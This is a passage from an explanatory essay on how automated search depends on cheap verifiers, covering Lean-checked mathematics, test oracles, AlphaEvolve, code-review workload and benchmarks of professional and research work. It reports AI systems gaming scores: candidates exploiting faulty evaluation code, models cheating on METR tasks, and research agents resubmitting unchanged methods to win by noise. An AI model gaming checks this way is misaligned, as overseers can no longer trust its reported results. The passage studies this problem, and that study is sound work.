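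A search across many statements makes these errors more prominent, because a mistake often makes a theorem much easier to prove or disprove. Suppose 50 of 1,000 open conjectures are wrongly stated. A prover that settles half of the faulty statements and 1% of the others will report about 35 successes, 25 of them worthless. *Formal Conjectures* reports that automated provers regularly attempt its whole collection, and that people who inspect the results mainly find faulty statements. The maintainers now use the provers partly to find these faults.

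Errors that make a theorem false are easier to notice than errors that make it trivial. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a Lean library for the theory of machine learning, calls a successful proof of a wrongly formalised statement the most dangerous failure the library's creators met. In the three cases it describes, an AI agent repeatedly approved a faulty statement, then kept failing to prove it and proposed larger and larger rewrites until a person found counterexamples. The paper recommends rechecking a statement when attempts to prove it keep failing. This is good advice, but it does not help catch a statement that has accidentally become trivial, because such a statement is easy to prove.

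It helps if somebody else wrote the statement before the search began, because then nobody can adjust the wording to suit the proof. Formal Conjectures already contained Lean versions of the Jacobian conjecture and the Hopf problem when mathematicians announced answers to them in 2026. Formal proofs against those statements then confirmed both answers.

Even an accurate translation of a vague question may require choosing what the question meant. AlphaProof Nexus, a later DeepMind system, attempted 353 statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. Adamczewski and Bloom note that these nine came from seven problems, of which only four were unambiguously resolved. One of the others used the word "density", which has several meanings in number theory, and Lean cannot determine which one Erdős intended. The system disproved the conjecture under one meaning and proved it under another, while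 a third version is still open.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, the model produced work that OpenAI considered worth publishing for about 9% of the problems.

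According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. The other 58% had only a written argument. These arguments had survived some selection from a much larger set, so the precision ceiling applies again, and their reliability depends on how many wrong arguments the selection let through. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland says he expects most of the results to be correct or repairable. He also expects errors in some proofs, possibly serious ones, and worries mainly about the proofs without a Lean version.

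OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error invalidated the argument in one, and the other two relied on the same construction. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others. These 17 are a small share of the total, but more may contain errors, since few people could have read more than a handful of the papers by then. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve.

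A Lean version of a proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying manuscript is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this with a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a faulty proof that factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the original expression equals 1 and the factorised one equals −1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to turn this proof into Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the result, which is a sound proof of a true theorem, but the written proof still contains the error.

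They found the same kind of mismatch in a much more important case. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a $1 million prize question about the equations of fluid motion, and published a paper and a Lean proof. One estimate in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean result uses five, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean proof establish different bounds by different arguments.

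Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean proof doesn't verify the paper's intermediate steps, not that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). The final theorem is also fairly trustworthy, since OpenAI's Lean code used the statement that Formal Conjectures had already published, with only technical changes. Mathematicians can therefore rely on the Lean proof to know whether the theorem is true, but not to reuse a lemma from page 95 of the paper.

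Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can translate every ambiguous mathematical text faithfully, and that the task is harder in general than the halting problem. This rules out a perfect automatic checker for translations, but mathematicians can still check a particular paper because the result concerns the worst case over all possible texts. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) proposes a compromise in which a language model judges whether a Lean statement matches the paper, and ordinary software checks the proof. The model can mislabel how faithful a statement is, but it can't turn an unproved result into a proved one.

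*A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) examines ten earlier results from August. A model produced the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then wrote the Lean versions. The audit treats the argument, manuscript and Lean certificate as answers to different questions, so confidence in one doesn't automatically carry over to the others.

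Mathematicians also want qualities that no proof checker measures, such as novelty and clarity. Scientific American reports that one of Astra's celebrated results was less novel than it had seemed, because its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Infobae reports that one mathematician described some of the October manuscripts as "AI slop" and that another couldn't follow the paper on one of his favourite problems. A search that keeps whatever Lean accepts doesn't select for proofs that teach people something.

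In late October, OpenAI claimed three further results. One was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain computations must take, published with a Lean version. Inc. Russia reports that two of the researchers who proposed the hypothesis in 1999 are among the experts examining the disproof. Another was a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense. A committee of physicists held this proof back until November. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a hostile blog post, says the committee's assessments mainly check that the Lean version agrees with the written claims. It also denies that the result solves half of the prize problem on Yang–Mills theory, as its supporters had claimed. Physicists and mathematicians have to judge whether a theorem answers the prize question,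 and they can disagree even if the Lean proof is flawless.

### Who knows the right answer to a test?

A unit test can't check anything unless somebody knows the right answer. Researchers call the difficulty of finding one the test oracle problem. An oracle in this sense is any means of telling whether an output is right, and unlike the oracle verifier defined earlier, it can be fallible. Elaine Weyuker's *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982) pointed out that some programs have no oracle, or have one that takes an impractical amount of work to use. People often write a program because they can't work out the answer themselves.

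Barr, Harman and colleagues reviewed the substitutes in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015). Some behavior, such as crashing, is wrong for almost any program. A formal specification, where one exists, can supply right answers, and so can an earlier version of the software. Testers can also check relations between outputs. The programmer with the calendar function could shuffle a list of meetings and confirm that the merged result stays the same, without knowing what the result should be. She could generate thousands of such tests automatically, but a function that always returned an empty calendar would pass them all.

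Tests for real software can also reject correct work. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of 500 real programming problems that people had already screened for quality. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. The 138 problems weren't a random sample, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole set. On the affected problems, a search could find a correct repair, discard it, and keep looking for one that passed the faulty tests.

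A repair can pass the tests and still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined this in 2025 on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of them, but none of it was ready to merge. Typical faults included missing tests, poor documentation and code that didn't meet the project's standards.

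In a March 2026 follow-up, METR asked project maintainers to review repairs from SWE-bench Verified that had passed the tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. The repairs came from 2024 and 2025 models, which could not respond to the maintainers' comments as a human contributor would. A better prompt or a round of feedback might have made many of the repairs acceptable, but the feedback would have come from a person, and a loop that needs a maintainer's opinion on every candidate no longer has a cheap verifier.

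The conditions are much better when new code has to do exactly what old code already does. One example is Jarred Sumner's July 2026 port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig to another language, Rust. Bun's tests are mostly written in TypeScript, a close relative of JavaScript, and check what Bun does from the outside, so they can be used on a Rust version as easily as on a Zig version. For cases the tests don't cover, a developer can run both versions and compare the results, without having to write down the correct answers first.

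This makes porting a large program better suited to automated search than writing a small program that does something new. It also hides much of the work behind the verifier, since Bun's developers had built up the tests over years. The old program's bugs are part of the answer key, so if the Zig and Rust versions give the same wrong answer, comparing them won't reveal the error. Neither the comparison nor the tests will show whether people can easily maintain the new code.

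### Searching for a higher score

With a score, a searcher can tell which of two imperfect candidates is better and build on it. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes et al., 2023) describes how DeepMind's FunSearch used scores this way to work on the cap set problem. The problem is to find how many points one can choose from a grid, with three possible values for each coordinate, so that no three lie on a line.

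FunSearch didn't write down sets of points directly. It searched for a short function that gives every point a priority. A fixed program then went through the points in order of priority and added each one unless it would complete a line. The score was the number of points in the finished set. The search worked as follows:

1. Store a few working programs with their scores.
2. Put two of the better ones in a prompt and ask a language model for an improved version.
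3. Run the new program, discard it if it fails, and otherwise store it with its score.
4. Repeat, with several separate populations of programs, and periodically replace the worst populations with copies of programs from the best.

The separate populations stop one early success from taking over the whole search, which is a version of Cziko's advice to try some doses far from the current best. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, while the best known before had 496. Anyone can check that the set contains no lines and count its points. There is practically no specification gap, because a mathematician who wants a large cap set wants exactly that count to be high.

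AlphaEvolve, the 2025 successor and Wei's favourite example, works on whole programs instead of one short function. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluation function. The system picks earlier programs from its database, uses a Gemini model to edit them, runs the edited program and stores its scores. It can test candidates on easy cases first and drop the failures before running tests that need more computation, much as two-stage checking does. Among other results, it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. Google also reports that a scheduling rule it found recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity on average. The rule had to work in simulations before Google could use it, so its score was a stand-in for performance in real data centres.

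Later systems need fewer trials. ShinkaEvolve, which Sakana AI released in 2025, used about 150 candidate programs to improve on AlphaEvolve's packing of 26 circles in a square, whereas FunSearch typically generated around a million for a problem. The problems and models differ, so the ratio is weak evidence about the search methods, but it is consistent with the earlier point that a better generator makes slower or more compute-intensive checks practical.

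Such quickly computed scores exist for only a small part of mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement rather than an object that a computer can measure. Even when a problem asks for an object, the check may be weaker than it looks. HorizonMath, a benchmark of such problems, accepts some formulas because they match a known number to many decimal places, but treats them as conjectures until someone proves them. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems from a similar benchmark because their verifiers couldn't recognise correct solutions reliably enough. It also estimates that 10–40% of that benchmark's problems have no solution of the required kind, in which case a search can run forever without showing why it fails.

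### Gains on short training runs

Training a language model takes a long time, so a search for better training methods needs a faster way to test each change. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a simple loop called autoresearch. An AI agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and measures how well it predicts text it hasn't seen. The agent keeps the edit if the score improves and otherwise undoes it. This allows about twelve experiments an hour on one processor.

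The five-minute score is a vicarious selector, and it could easily mislead. An edit that speeds up the first few minutes of learning might do harm later, and one that suits a small model might not suit a large one. Also, if an agent tries hundreds of edits and keeps every apparent improvement on the same test text, some of those improvements will be due to luck.

After the loop had run for about two days on a 12-layer model, Karpathy tried about 20 of its improvements on a 24-layer model. He reported that they carried over and together cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, an 11% reduction on a task that an expert had already tuned by hand. The result is convincing because the loop itself didn't use the 24-layer test. But the largest models are thousands of times bigger, so the same edits might still fail on them.

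### When the search finds a fault in the scoring

A search can raise its score by solving the problem or by exploiting a fault in the scoring. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner repeatedly saw the second when they applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). They had to tighten their evaluation code when candidates scored well without being valid solutions. In mathematics this is usually just an inconvenience, because an expert can look at a surprising record and see what is wrong.

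Cheating is a bigger problem when there are many successes to check and each is long. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR put the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours or at over 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model had cheated. Automatic scores alone can't distinguish real successes from false ones, so someone has to examine how the model got them, and this takes much of the labour that automatic scoring was supposed to save.

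## Which valuable kinds of work lack a cheap verifier

Proof checkers, test suites and numerical scores cover only a small part of what people do for a living. A lawyer, a head teacher or a finance minister has no way to get twenty drafts graded overnight, and according to premise 4, much valuable work lacks such a check. How serious the problem is depends on why the check is missing, because money can remove some of the causes but not others.

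### Why the check is missing

Teachers can find out within days whether students passed a test, but it takes years to find out whether they learned anything that lasts. Test scores can also be a misleading guide to lasting learning. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) studied the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random and gives everyone on a course the same exams. Students of less experienced calculus professors did better in that course, but students of more experienced professors did better in later courses that built on it. A search that selected for scores in the first course would have favoured the professors whose students did worse later.

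Probability estimates about one-off cases are hard to verify. In 2011, US officials gave President Obama estimates ranging from about 40% to 95% that Osama bin Laden was living in a particular compound in Pakistan. He was there, but that outcome favours an estimate of 95% over one of 60% by only 1.6 to 1 (0.95/0.60). Someone would need to check many similar estimates to tell which official to trust.

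Often nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. A company that grew after a reorganisation might have grown faster without it. A comparison group can fill this gap if there are enough similar cases. Suppose one sales pitch succeeds half the time and another 60% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, a firm needs to try each pitch on

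n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 384

customers. A call centre can do that in a few days, but a board deciding on a merger gets one attempt.

Even with a good comparison, people may disagree about what counts as success. In 2008, Oregon held a lottery for places in Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes, so the people who lost could serve as a comparison group. After about two years, coverage had reduced depression and financial strain, but researchers found no statistically significant improvement in blood pressure, cholesterol or blood sugar. Supporters and opponents of expanding Medicaid both cited the results, partly because they wanted different things from the program.

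Experts also disagree about work in their own field. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. If someone submits many machine-written papers to such inconsistent reviewers and reports only the acceptances, readers learn little about the system that wrote the papers.

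Finally, an opponent can respond to the search itself. When a company tries out bargaining tactics on its suppliers, the suppliers learn what to expect, so a tactic that passed last year's check may fail this year.

### Twelve kinds of work

The table lists the main obstacles and the best partial check for each of twelve kinds of work. The entries are judgements about typical cases, and a specialist might reasonably change some of them.

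| Work | What is hard to check | Main obstacles | Best partial check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Whether the manufactured chip works in every situation | Late result | Simulation, and formal proofs about parts of the circuit |
| Tax returns | Whether a court would allow a doubtful deduction | Late result, expert disagreement | Arithmetic, and matching against records from employers and banks |
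| Contract drafting | How a clause would hold up in a dispute | Late result, reacting opponent | Software that finds undefined terms, and a second lawyer |
| Diagnosis | Whether the diagnosis was right when no definitive test exists | Late result, no view of the alternative | Scans, biopsies and follow-up appointments |
| Teaching | What pupils can still do years later | Late result, no view of the alternative | Exams, especially in the next course |
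| Management | Whether another decision would have worked better | No view of the alternative | Trying a change in some branches first |
| Building a company | Whether enough people will pay for the product | Late result, no repetition | Prototypes and advance orders |
| Public policy | Whether the policy caused the change, and whether the change was worth it | No view of the alternative, disagreement about goals | Pilot schemes with random selection |
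| Intelligence analysis | Whether a judgement about a hidden fact was sound | No repetition, reacting opponent | Independent sources, and scores for many past judgements |
| Military planning | Whether the plan survives contact with an enemy | No repetition, reacting opponent | Supply calculations and wargames |
| Diplomacy | Whether the other side would have accepted better terms | No view of the alternative, reacting opponent | Checking drafts for contradictions, and advice from people who know the other side |
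| AI safety research | Whether a method works on future systems and on failures nobody has measured | Late result, expert disagreement | Benchmarks for known failures |

Chip design has some of the best checks in the table, partly because mistakes are so expensive. In the 1990s, a division error in the Pentium processor cost Intel $475 million. Engineers now simulate a design at length and prove some properties of its circuits before it is manufactured. This supports ARC Prize's view that many fields lack verifiers only because nobody has paid for them. The view is less convincing for diplomacy, since more research funding wouldn't let anyone know for certain what terms the other side would have accepted.

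### Checkable tasks in hard-to-check jobs

Every row in the table mixes tasks that are easy to check with tasks that aren't. Software can confirm that a contract defines its terms and that every cross-reference leads to the right clause. A second lawyer can judge in an hour whether the limit on liability covers the client's main risks. Only a dispute would show how a court reads that limit, and most contracts never get that far. A loop could remove drafting errors at almost no cost and look for a better liability clause at an hour's fee per candidate. It couldn't search directly for the clause that would do best in court.

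Splitting up the job creates a specification gap if the search uses only the easy checks. For example, the draft with the fewest undefined terms might be a short one that leaves out the client's most awkward risk.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a collection of tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong and colleagues found these tasks more laborious to grade than most standard benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65% on the marking scheme. That doesn't mean they could do 65% of the work unaided, because a research plan can earn most of its marks and still need someone to rethink it.

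Models can improve at tasks that only people can grade. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based tasks from across the US labour market. They found broad, continuous gains and little evidence of sudden jumps confined to narrow groups of tasks. The lack of a verifier therefore seems to limit the gains from search more than the quality of a model's first attempt. But these ratings measure how well models do a task, not how much effort it takes to check the result, so they don't show how much of the economy premise 4 covers.

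### When producing work is cheaper than checking it

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, base an economic theory on this difference, comparing the cost of automating a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. In their model, the cost of automation falls as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates. The cost of verification does not fall as fast because it depends on human attention and slow feedback. The model uses these two costs to divide work into four zones.

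| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Catalini and colleagues worry most about the Runaway Risk Zone. A firm there can produce plausible work for almost nothing and has a reason to use it unchecked, because it keeps the profit while other people bear some of the risk. The researchers expect this zone to grow and predict a shortage of people who can verify work, since experts develop their judgement by doing the junior work that firms are now automating.

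As evidence, they point to the first popular AI products: chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which a user can check in seconds. This fits the theory, but these were also among the things early models did best.

The theory depends on verification staying expensive. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI gives false confidence, because both can share blind spots. This is a serious objection to using one language model to grade another, but it applies much less to using a proof checker or comparing an old program with its replacement. Catalini and colleagues also expect AI to make more of the world measurable, which would make some checks cheaper.

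A second difficulty is that the checking time needed for each good result depends on how often the generator succeeds, as well as on how long each check takes. As the formula (g + v)/p showed, a better generator needs fewer checks for each success, so human checking can take less time per good result even if people never get any faster. But firms may produce so much more that total checking still rises, and a better generator's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, as they were in the HumanEval programs.

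The model can't show which effect is larger or how much work falls into each zone. Software companies offer some evidence, since they adopted AI early and keep detailed records.

### More code, but fewer extra releases

Software is easier to check than the work of any other large profession. Yet in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that much of the extra code developers wrote with AI tools didn't lead to extra products. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own.

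| Measure | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one input is a poor replacement for the other. If both inputs have equal weight, which is an assumption made here only for illustration, a stage's output is

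Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where X is the material arriving from the previous stage and H is human effort. Starting from X = H = 1, doubling X raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of X raises it by only 26% if H stays the same.

The human effort in this model includes reviewing code, managing releases and perhaps deciding what to build, so the figures are consistent with a shortage of verification but do not show that this shortage is the main cause. A count of releases also misses any increase in what each release contains.

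Demirer and colleagues looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 on most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen on any. A growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. The apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them yet, and the data aren't enough to tell which. Either way, a test suite couldn't have predicted the result, because whether people want an app is a property external to its code.

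He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied checking more directly in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, using records from a business software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The paper's more cautious main estimate of the gain from AI, which allows for company-wide changes, is about 46%.

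The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

He et al. found no sudden drop in quality, although this looks like a move into the Runaway Risk Zone. The company didn't reverse a larger share of its changes than before. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same project. People may have been reviewing many changes that didn't need review, or the damage may take longer to appear, since these measures miss outages, undiscovered bugs and code that is hard to maintain.

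Other research gives little reason to think automated review has solved the problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed code reviewers and found no evidence that AI review removes the difficulty caused by growing volume. Its data are correlational, and interviews suggest that overloaded reviewers may be more likely to adopt AI. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. It also cites evidence that many AI-written pull requests get no review.

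### Freelance projects that need human graders

Outside programming, checking often means opening the finished work and looking at it. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects that freelancers had completed, such as animations, floor plans and product designs. Each comes with the client's brief, the necessary files and the professional's finished work. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI system passes if human graders think that a reasonable client would accept its work and that it meets the brief at least as well as the professional's.

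Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed marking schemes for each project in Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, but work could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. They also couldn't automate the grading, because graders have to open many kinds of files and use specialised software. Instead, three people grade each project, with a reported agreement of 94.4%. Agreement would be high even by chance, because the best system passed only 2.5% of projects when the index began, and two graders who each passed 2.5% at random would agree about 95% of the time.

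The index also leaves out much of the work that premise 4 is about. Mazeika and colleagues excluded 21 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a freelance platform, some because they involved physical labour and others because they were awkward to display to graders. They also excluded work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. Graders judge an internal property of the remaining projects. They can say whether an advertisement looks professional, but not whether it would sell anything.

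Scores have still risen quickly. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 passed 15.8% of projects in 2026, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Some of the gain may come from better software and larger budgets. The newer systems could use more than 30 professional applications and had up to 24 hours and $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5.

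A simple script could catch many of the early failures. Scale AI reports that 35.7% of failed projects were incomplete and 17.6% had technical faults such as empty or corrupt files (a project could fail for several reasons). But the most common fault, at 45.6%, was poor quality, which is much harder to check automatically.

The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge, a language model that opened both versions of a project and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Center adjusted the judge to match human grades of older models' work, then tested it on two newer models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%, so people accepted at most 35% of the projects the judge passed. For Opus 4.8, the limit was 44%. The judge still put the models in nearly the right order, so it was useful for comparing systems but would be risky for deciding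 what to send to a client.

However, the newer systems did use an imperfect check during the work itself. A second AI agent inspected each draft and sent it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety says this improved the results, though it doesn't say by how much. If so, a loop can benefit from a verifier that would be too unreliable to make the final decision.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed this index, GDPval (OpenAI's test of professional tasks) and another benchmark. They expect progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI can do whole jobs. A freelancer with a complete brief doesn't have to find out what the client wants, which is one of the harder parts of many jobs.

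### What wargames can check

Military planners have an especially hard time checking their work, because a war happens once and the enemy reacts. Instead, they test plans in simulators and wargames. A simulator can check the parts of a plan that depend on physics and arithmetic, such as whether the fuel will last or whether an aircraft can reach its target. A wargame adds people who play the enemy. Wargames are better at rejecting plans than at confirming them, because a player's winning reply reveals a weakness, but a real enemy might still find one that every player missed.

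In Millennium Challenge, a large US military exercise in 2002, the retired general Paul Van Riper played the enemy. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so the US side couldn't intercept them, then sank 16 of its ships in a simulated missile attack. The organisers restored the ships so the exercise could continue, and later restricted what he could do. They had practical reasons, since thousands of troops were taking part, but the eventual US victory was poor evidence for the US plan because they had changed the test after the plan failed it.

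Language models can play such games thousands of times at little expense, which makes them tempting as verifiers. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), models ran eight fictional countries, choosing actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. All five models tested escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

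These models are several generations old, so their behaviour may not be typical of current ones. A more lasting problem is that a language model invented the consequences, so a search that used this game as its verifier would find plans that suit that model's picture of world politics.

Comparing models with experts helps only a little. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave language models and more than 100 national security experts the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', with significant differences in particular actions. But even a perfect match would only show that the models choose as experts do, and the experts' choices have not been tested in a real war of this kind.

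Real diplomacy has no agreed score, and both sides may claim victory after signing the same treaty. The board game Diplomacy is much easier to check because its rules determine who has won. In 2022, Meta's Cicero placed in the top tenth of players who had played more than one game in an online league. Some offensive cyber work is also easy to check, because an attacker who takes control of a computer can tell at once.

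### Measurable and open-ended AI research

Two 2026 studies gave research problems to agents running Claude Opus 4.8 and got very different results. In one, a set of benchmarks scored each attempt. In the other, the agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. For each problem, five agents at Anthropic searched in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read about earlier attempts, proposed a training method and applied it to a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, and the agent used the result to plan its next attempt. The agents' weights stayed fixed, so this was a generate-and-test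 loop, even though each candidate was a way of training another model.

The score was designed to give little reward for exploiting a single benchmark. For each benchmark, the program measured the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one, and calculated what fraction of it the method had closed. It then took the geometric mean of these fractions. With two benchmarks, closing 64% of one gap and 1% of the other gives √(0.64 × 0.01), or 8%, while an ordinary average would give 32.5%. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

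For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner let agents optimise for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over. So the breadth of the check mattered as well as how easy it was to run.

They also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favors the agents because the researchers submitted their ideas once and couldn't revise them after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scores, some of which were high by luck. If 150 equally good methods differed in score only through random noise, the best score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations too high.

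Some agents tried to exploit that noise. Of 1,601 attempts, 39 involved cheating, and in 26 of those an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Only one cheating attempt reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a rerun of a method that already worked.

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data have changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for experiments. The papers' authors then graded the results as they would submissions to a leading conference.

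The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible ideas but abandoned the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unused.

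A missing verifier doesn't fully explain this failure. The agents could ask AI reviewers for feedback, and those reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human authors. But the agents added qualifications to their claims instead of redesigning the research, which is what it needed. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewing tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the AI reviewers may not have been good judges, because a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right about two bad papers.

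The contrast between the studies is suggestive, but they differ in more than how easy the work was to check. Anthropic's agents made about 150 scored attempts per problem, while each of Kirgis and colleagues' agents produced one paper. The agents in the second study also had to meet a much higher human standard, matching months of work by specialists. Their graders knew an AI had written the papers. A second test on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had similar results, but two questions are a very small sample.

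For AI safety, the most worrying outcome would be convincing research that is wrong. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that this could happen even if the AI systems doing the research aren't trying to deceive anyone. Some of the research relies on judgements that people find hard to supervise, so both humans and agents could miss the same systematic error and trust a system that isn't safe.

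Anthropic's agents avoided much of this problem by working on failures that already had benchmarks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that such agents would have nothing to optimise for rare or unknown failures. Other failures may appear only after a system has worked for days, so each check would take far longer than a 30-minute training run and a benchmark. They therefore worry that safety could improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

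## Learned judges of answers that an expert could check

An expert can judge a contract or a spreadsheet by examining it, but this takes time. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected tasks from 44 occupations in fields such as law, nursing and finance, and asked professionals to compare AI systems' work with a human professional's. On a set of 220 tasks, a professional took 404 minutes on average to do the work, and another took 109 minutes to review a model's version.

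Suppose someone keeps requesting new versions until a reviewer prefers one to the human's work. If the model takes M minutes, the review takes R, and each version wins with probability w, the expected time is (M + R)/w. This is the cost formula (g + v)/p with minutes in place of dollars. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and won 39% of its comparisons, so the loop would take about 290 minutes, only 28% less than doing the work by hand. GPT-4o won 12.5%, so its loop would take more than twice as long as working by hand. Both estimates use an average win rate, so they omit the extra time spent on tasks where the model almost always fails.

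A learned judge is attractive because it could save time. If an equally accurate judge took no time, GPT-5's loop would need about 12 minutes. Like a test suite, a learned judge is a vicarious selector, but people can build one for work that no test suite covers, and they can compare its verdicts with experts' before relying on it. To help a search, it has to separate right answers from wrong ones among those the search's particular generator writes. If the search uses several judges, they also need to make different mistakes.

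### How people build a judge

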